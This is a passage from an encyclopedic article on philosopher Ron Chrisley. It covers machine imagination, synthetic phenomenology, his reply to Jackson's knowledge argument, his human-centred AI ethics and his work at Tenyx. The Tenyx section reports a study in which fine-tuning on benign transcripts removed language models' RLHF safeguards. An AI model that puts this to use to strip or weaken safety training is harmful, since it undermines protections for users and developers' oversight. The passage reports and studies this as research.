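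If the strong aim succeeded, the machines might suffer, and Metzinger had warned that this could be a reason not to start. In their survey, Chrisley and his co-authors called a ban "rather overzealous", arguing that children will probably suffer too and nobody thinks that having them is therefore wrong. They conceded, however, that artificial minds might differ from ours in profound and unpredictable ways. This weakens their comparison, because parents have a fair idea of what hurts a child and how to help.

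### Robots that predict what they will sense

Much of the work at the 2005 symposium was about imagination, which Chrisley had been early to study. In a 1990 paper on how networks build and use cognitive maps, he used a simple recurrent network, the type he had worked with at Xerox PARC, to enable a robot to predict its own sensory input.

The network receives the robot's current sensory input and a possible movement, and predicts what the robot would sense after making that movement. It can then take this prediction as its sensory input, along with a second movement, and predict what the robot would sense after both. Repeating this lets the robot "imagine" a sequence of movements and sensations while standing still. The first intended use was planning, because the robot could look for a good route without physically trying each one.

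Some researchers think this ability is central to consciousness, because such a robot has internal states in the same format as its perceptions but about things that are not present, which looks something like an inner life. Chrisley and colleagues were more cautious and said it was hard to say exactly why imagination should be essential. They also noted, as researchers had recognised from the start, that a robot that predicts only raw sensor readings cannot imagine anything more general, such as "a corridor and then a corner".

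At the symposium, John Stening, Henrik Jacobsson and Tom Ziemke presented a robot that did better. It grouped its sensory and motor states into a few categories and imagined sequences of those categories. The experimenters could then convert an imagined sequence back into sensations and movements and draw the result. The drawing for a robot with five categories looked much more like the space as a person would see it than the drawing for a robot with three. But the three-category robot's imagined world closely matched the world as that robot perceived it, so its imagination was working well, which a comparison of the drawings with a floor plan would not have shown.

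### Pictures in place of words

The drawings helped with the problem Chrisley had taken to Oxford: how to specify non-conceptual content. In *Taking embodiment seriously* (1994), he argued that the usual "that"-clauses, as in "she sees that the cup is on the table", cannot specify this content. He thought a better method would use the fact that such content belongs to a system with a body, in a particular environment.

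He proposed several alternatives, which Gamez summarises. One is to list the perceptual or computational states and abilities that give a robot the content in question. Another is to build or demonstrate a system with the relevant abilities. A person can also point to a state of themselves or their surroundings that goes with having the content, for example by standing in a particular spot and saying "it looks like this from here".

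Chrisley took the idea further with Parthemore, who was one of the nine reviewers of *Artificial Consciousness*. Sussex's repository lists their joint work under the Department of Informatics. In 2007 they published the papers *Robotic Specification of the Non-Conceptual Content of Visual Experience*, in the proceedings of an American symposium on AI and consciousness, and *Synthetic Phenomenology*, in the special issue that Chrisley co-edited.

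Chrisley and Parthemore proposed using pictures to specify what a visual experience represents. A picture can evoke this content by giving the viewer an experience with the same content, as a blurred photograph might show a friend how things look without glasses. It can also refer to the content, as a weather map refers to temperatures without making the viewer feel them. Drawing such pictures by hand and fitting them together would be laborious, so they suggested generating them with a robot or a simulated agent that perceives and acts. The robot would model a hypothetical organism, and the pictures would specify that organism's experience, so the robot itself would not have to be conscious.

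Such a picture is built from what the robot expects to see after each movement it could make. For example, suppose a robot's camera can point left, centre or right and records only brightness, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The robot has looked around and found a dark plant on the left (0.2), a grey wall in the centre (0.5) and a bright window on the right (0.9). It now faces the wall and expects a reading of 0.2 if it turns left and 0.9 if it turns right, so its picture is a row of three squares: dark grey, mid-grey and nearly white.

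Someone now takes the plant away, exposing a pale shelf with a brightness of 0.8. A photograph of the room would show the shelf at once, but the robot's picture stays the same because its expectations have not changed. When the robot turns left, its expectation is wrong by 0.6. If it corrects half of each error, the left square changes to 0.5 after one look and 0.65 after a second. Because the picture shows the room as the robot takes it to be, including its mistakes, it is a better candidate than a photograph for showing a point of view.

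Even the arrangement of the squares can mislead. Suppose the robot, facing the wall, predicts what it would see if it turned left and then right again. It should predict 0.5, the value for the wall. If it predicts 0.7, it has not learned that the second movement undoes the first, and drawing its expectations in a row wrongly suggests that it has that grasp of space. The 2005 survey made this criticism of earlier work that plotted a robot's sensations on an objective map, including Chrisley's own 1993 paper.

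### Does the picture show anyone's experience?

Chrisley's 2009 paper *Synthetic Phenomenology* gave the term two senses. The first is any attempt to describe the experiential states that an artefact has or models. The second is any attempt to use an artefact to help specify experiential states, whether of a natural creature or a machine. Chrisley argued that researchers in machine consciousness should pay more attention to the first, and that the second could solve some problems that ordinary descriptions of experience cannot. The 2007 studies with Parthemore used the second approach.

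A picture of a robot's expectations may not describe any experience. Gamez observed that a description of a machine's internal states describes its experience only if the machine can have experiences and those states are conscious. Human brains have many states that are not conscious, and a conscious machine would probably have some too.

The first condition does not matter for the 2007 studies, because Chrisley and Parthemore did not need their robot to have experiences. The second still applies to the organism the robot models. An animal might use expectations like the robot's to steer its eyes even if those expectations made no difference to how things look to it. The three squares would then accurately record something about the animal, but not its visual experience.

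Whether this is likely depends on one's theory of perception. Researchers who think that seeing consists largely in knowing how sensations would change with movement will regard the robot's expectations as central. Those who think that experience depends on a detailed internal image will find the pictures less convincing. Experiments could help a little. If the row of squares is a good model of someone's visual experience, that person should not notice the missing plant until they look left. But this result would show only that the model predicts what people notice, which does not establish that it captures what their experience is like.

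Another problem is that someone looking at the row sees all three squares at once, equally clearly, while the robot sees one part of the room at a time. The picture therefore fails to evoke the robot's or the organism's point of view. It works better as a way of referring, with a written key that explains how to read it. The key has to use words, but it only has to explain the system of depiction, just as a weather map's legend explains the colours without describing the weather in every town.

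The method is more reliable for comparing machines than for describing people. Stening's drawings showed a real difference between two robots without anyone deciding whether either was conscious. To show a difference between two people, or between a person and a bat, a researcher would first need good evidence that the robot models them in the right respects. Chrisley and Parthemore described their work as taking the first steps.

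### Later uses of the term

Synthetic phenomenology predates Chrisley and Parthemore's journal paper, although the repository entry describes the paper as introducing a new subfield. The 2005 survey had already called synthetic phenomenology a "sub-field", and Gamez had used the term in the title of his paper at the same symposium. Gamez traces the term to a 1998 talk by J. Scott Jordan, who used it to mean the creation of experiential states. By the time of Gamez's review, researchers in machine consciousness more often used it to mean working out whether artificial systems can have such states and, if so, describing them.

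Chrisley and Parthemore had tried to distinguish the two projects by using "synthetic phenomenality" for creating, simulating or modelling experiential states in an artefact. Not everyone adopted the distinction. In *On the practical nature of artificial qualia*, Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis (2010) wanted a formal or at least functional definition of artificial qualia so that synthetic phenomenology could have sound engineering principles. They used "synthetic phenomenology" to cover the engineering of experience itself, and the term was still used in that sense in 2025.

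## Research and public statements on AI since 2019

In 2019 Chrisley returned to Stanford as a visiting scholar at its new Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). He stayed into 2020 and was also a visiting professor in Symbolic Systems, the subject of his first degree. According to AMLD, the University of Sussex funded the fellowship with donations from the Aphorism Foundation and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman.

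After the visit he took on roles in two European research networks, according to RegHorizon's *Dr. Ron Chrisley*. He was a "partner leader" in HumanE AI Net, a network for research on AI that works alongside people, which probably means he led Sussex's part in it. He also advised the ethics working group of NEUROTECH, a network for computing hardware modelled on the nervous system.

A bibliography of Chrisley's computer science papers lists one from 2019, on machines that monitor their own thinking, two from 2020, and none since. One of the 2020 papers challenges a famous argument that no physical account of the mind, including his and Sloman's, can be complete.

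### The scientist who has never seen red

The philosopher Frank Jackson published the knowledge argument in 1982. In it, a scientist named Mary has never experienced colour, but has learned all the physical facts from lectures on a black-and-white television in a black-and-white room. When she leaves the room and sees something red, it seems obvious that she learns what it is like to see red. But she already knew all the physical facts, so Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical and that physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is false.

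The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* quotes Jackson's stipulation that Mary also knows all about functional roles. The argument therefore threatens functionalism as well. If it works, Mary could know everything about the virtual machine running in someone's brain and still not know what red looks like to them.

In *Artificial consciousness, meta-knowledge, and physical omniscience* (2020), Chrisley replied that Jackson's story about Mary contradicts itself. His reply uses epistemic blindspots, which are facts that a particular person cannot know but other people may know. For example, it might be raining without Mary knowing it. Mary could never know that whole fact, because she would have to know that it is raining and also know that she does not know it.

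Chrisley needed a physical fact that Mary cannot know before she sees red but can know afterwards. He called the one he constructed a "recursive conditional epistemic blindspot": recursive because it refers to itself, and conditional because it has an "if" in it. The following statement, B, fits that description:

B: If Mary has not seen red by a given time, then she does not know B at that time.

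Suppose Mary knows B while she is in her room. Nobody can know something false, so B is true. But if B is true, she does not know it, which is a contradiction. So she cannot know B in the room, and since that is all B means, B is true. Once she has seen a tomato, B no longer rules out her knowing it, and she can come to know it by the same reasoning.

B is also a physical fact if physicalism is true, because seeing red and knowing things are then physical states of Mary. Denying that facts about knowledge are physical would assume what the argument is supposed to prove. So there is at least one physical fact that Mary does not know in her room, and the story of a physically omniscient Mary who has never seen red is inconsistent.

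A defender of Jackson can repair the story by letting Mary know only the physical facts she can consistently know. Chrisley answered that the repaired argument is invalid. Mary learns something when she leaves, but it could be a physical fact like B, so it no longer follows that what she learns is non-physical.

But B has nothing to do with what red looks like. Telling Mary about B as she walked out of the door would not help her imagine a tomato. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates out the claim on which Jackson's argument mainly depends, that nobody could use reason alone to deduce what Mary learns, even given the complete physical truth. This claim does not require anyone to know that truth. A defender could imagine it written in a book and ask whether a perfect reasoner could work out from the book what red looks like. B does not help the physicalist here, because a few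 lines of reasoning are enough to establish it.

Chrisley could say that the burden of proof now falls on the argument's defenders. Mary's story was supposed to show that the look of red is not physical, and if some physical facts can be known only after seeing red, defenders have to show that the look of red is not one of them. That is a fair logical point, but most people who find the argument convincing do so because they cannot see how any amount of physics would tell Mary what red looks like, and B does little to weaken that intuition.

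B has a problem of its own. Mary could work through the proof of B while still in her room, and she would then have a valid proof of something she doesn't know. Logicians call this kind of problem the knower paradox, and it affects any blindspot of this kind that Mary could prove herself.

Others have also denied that Mary could know everything physical. A reviewer, in *There's Something About Mary* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), pointed out that the physical facts presumably rule out physically omniscient scientists, so supposing that Mary is one leads to a contradiction. Chrisley added that a fact becomes knowable to Mary when she sees red. Moran, in *Grounding physicalism and the knowledge argument*, went further and argued that the facts Mary lacks are facts about experience, which he counts as physical because of what they are grounded in. This addresses the look of red directly,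 but it depends on a contested view of what makes a fact physical. Ismael and Rovelli (2025), in *A response to Mary*, argued that if physicalism is true, knowledge must itself be physically realised, so some knowledge can be out of reach from a third-person perspective without threatening physicalism.

Chrisley's earlier work with Sloman suggests a more natural reply than B. In their account, a system that sorts its own internal states develops private ways of thinking about them. When Mary sees red, her brain has a new state to sort, and she gains a new way of thinking about something physical she had already read about. This would explain why she feels she has learned something, and why no lecture could have taught her it.

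### Against ethical robots

Chrisley's work on the ethics of AI starts from the view that AI systems and robots have cognitive states, but have no welfare and are not responsible for what they do. He set this out in *A human-centered approach to AI ethics* (2020), a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, and in a talk at Stanford in May 2020 called "Against Ethical Robots".

In his abstract for the talk, in Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Ron Chrisley* (2020), Chrisley argues that AI requires new ethical principles, for reasons that have to do with people. He rejects the complacent view that existing principles are enough because AI is a technology like any other. He also rejects what he calls the "inflationary" view, that AI needs new principles because AI systems are themselves moral agents, or beings that can be wronged. The chapter allows, for instance, that violence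 towards a robot can be wrong even though nobody can harm a robot. A man who beats a robot dog in front of a child who loves it has done something wrong.

He applied the same thinking to design. Much machine learning technology only turns an input into an output, as when a driverless car turns a camera image into a movement of the steering wheel. Chrisley thought this was not enough, because ethics also depends on what the car would have done in other circumstances. A car that swerves away from a cyclist has done well only if it would not have swerved into a crowd on the pavement. He argued that to get this right, at least part of the process must be deliberative, like the second layer in his and Sloman's design for the mind.

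However, he did not want the car to deliberate about its own duties, since it has none and will not have any for the foreseeable future. A care-home robot, for example, might be able to lock a door to stop a confused resident from wandering into the road. If it were built to reason like a human carer, it would consider whether it was permitted to restrain him. In Chrisley's view, that question has no good answer, because a robot is not the kind of thing that can have permission. The designers should instead have it work out what the staff are permitted to do, and what they would be to blame for if it locked the door or left it open. The same robot might have to act differently in a family home, because relatives and nurses have different authority. Class Central's *Against Ethical Robots with Ron Chrisley* lists the section titles of the recorded talk, which include "culpability matrices"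 and a case that the conventional method "gets wrong". These titles suggest that he compared the two methods in terms of blame.

A 2007 paper in *AI Magazine*, described in the encyclopedia article *Machine ethics*, had already made the opposing case, arguing that machines need to represent ethical principles explicitly. The paper also showed that, at least in a limited domain, a machine could extract a principle from examples of ethical judgments and use it to guide its behaviour. Explicit principles are desirable because designers cannot foresee every situation a robot will meet, and because people can inspect and correct a principle that is written down.

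Much of this is compatible with what Chrisley wanted. Tax software calculates what its user owes without owing any tax itself, and a robot could likewise apply moral principles to people's obligations without having any of its own. The remaining disagreement is over who is responsible for the result. Chrisley told The Badger that this was a "difficult question" and that responsibility lay somewhere between the research and development teams, the policymakers and the people who use the systems. Spreading responsibility so widely could leave nobody to answer for a robot whose behaviour none of them could have predicted. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient, instead considers holding the robots themselves responsible and punishing them, while acknowledging that most theorists find the idea ludicrous. If Chrisley is right that robots have no welfare, it is hard to see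 what punishing them would achieve.

In the undated interview in The Badger, Chrisley said that robots and AI systems cannot be ethical in themselves, but that people can produce them ethically. He also saw no need to fear the systems themselves and called the "Terminator" scenario "irrelevant" in the present day. The interview probably took place around 2018, several years before ChatGPT, because it treats the experiment on unperceived sights and sounds, published that year, as recent.

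That view was common at the time, and he limited it to the present day. It is now a poor guide to the public debate. When Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) asked in *Expert Comment* what the public should demand from AI companies, those companies were themselves warning of existential risks from their technology. Chrisley's ethical position does not settle whether AI poses such risks, because a machine can be dangerous without being responsible for anything. There is no record of whether he has changed his mind about the risk.

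### Tenyx

According to his author biography, Chrisley co-founded the AI company Tenyx in 2021 and served as its chief scientific advisor. Cyprus Mail's *Salesforce to acquire AI voice agent firm Tenyx joining AI talent race* (2024) dates the company to 2022 and names only its chief executive, Itamar Arel, and its chief technology officer, Adam Earle, as co-founders. The company's announcement of May 2022, in AIwire's *AI Firm Tenyx Announces $15M in Seed Funding* (2022), lists Chrisley in the leadership team but misspells his name as "Christly". He clearly had a senior role early on, but the claim that he was a co-founder comes from his own biography.

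The team had previously built Apprente, which automated order-taking at drive-through restaurants. McDonald's bought Apprente. Tenyx made voice agents that talk to customers for businesses. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), Tenyx also built its own language model, TenyxChat, and a method of fine-tuning (training an existing model further on data for a particular job).

Fine-tuning can make a model forget what it learned earlier, as a very small network can illustrate. Suppose a network multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Its weights are 1 and 0, so it correctly gives 1 for the input (1, 0). It is then trained to give 3 for the input (1, 1), where it currently gives 1. The usual method splits the correction between the two weights, which become 2 and 1. This fixes the new answer but changes the old one from 1 to 2. Raising only the second weight, from 0 to 2, would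 have fixed the new answer and kept the old one. In a model with billions of weights, it is much harder to tell which changes will preserve the old answers.

Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Chrisley measured the damage from fine-tuning in *Forgetting and Toxicity in LLMs*, a study for Tenyx. They fine-tuned models on polite transcripts of customers booking hotel rooms, using methods from OpenAI, Together AI and Tenyx, as well as LoRA, a common open-source method. They then tested how well each model booked rooms, how constructively it responded to toxic comments, and how many general knowledge questions it could still answer. They used GPT-4 to mark the tests.

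All four methods made the models better at booking rooms and worse at handling toxic comments. Tenyx's method kept the most of the safeguards that developers had added through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. The other three largely removed them. Tenyx's method also reduced the model's general knowledge performance by only 3%. However, Tenyx was testing its own product, and the methods started from different models, including an OpenAI model several times larger than the rest. The fairest comparison is between Tenyx's method and LoRA, because both started from the same version of Llama 2. The headline of a trade report, *Voice AI Startup Tenyx Solves LLM ‘Catastrophic Forgetting’ During Fine-Tuning* (2023), overstated the results.

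The loss of safeguards is more interesting than the ranking, and it is a concrete example of the question Chrisley had found difficult in The Badger. The hotel transcripts contained nothing toxic, so a business that trained a model on them would have had no reason to expect it to become less safe. The business, the original developer and the supplier of the fine-tuning method could each plausibly blame the others if the model then insulted a customer.

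Salesforce, the business software company, agreed to buy Tenyx in September 2024 for an undisclosed price. It completed the purchase on 13 September and planned to add the voice technology to its customer service agents (Salesforce, 2024). Arel, Earle and their team were to join Salesforce, while Chrisley remained at Sussex.

### Talks since 2024

Chrisley has continued to speak about AI in public, but the written record of these talks consists mostly of titles and notices. In November 2024, HumanE AI Net published a video of him. According to its one-line description, he talks about AI systems that can help people and also be very good at perceiving the world. In March 2025, he gave a talk to software engineers called *Machine Consciousness? Get Real!* (2025). The title could be read as dismissing machine consciousness or as a call to take it seriously. The biography published with the talk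 describes him as a professor, so he held his chair by that month.

In 2026 Chrisley was due to discuss the effects of AI on the economy and culture above a pub in Brighton, with Mark Kennedy of Imperial College London and Oli Sharpe of the company GoMeta. On Meetup, the organisers promised a discussion that looked past the hype, but they did not describe Chrisley's views. Anil Seth was due to join him at that year's AICE Symposium round table. *AI and Consciousness* (2026), which argues for concentrating on questions that researchers can make progress on, cites Chrisley's ethics chapter.
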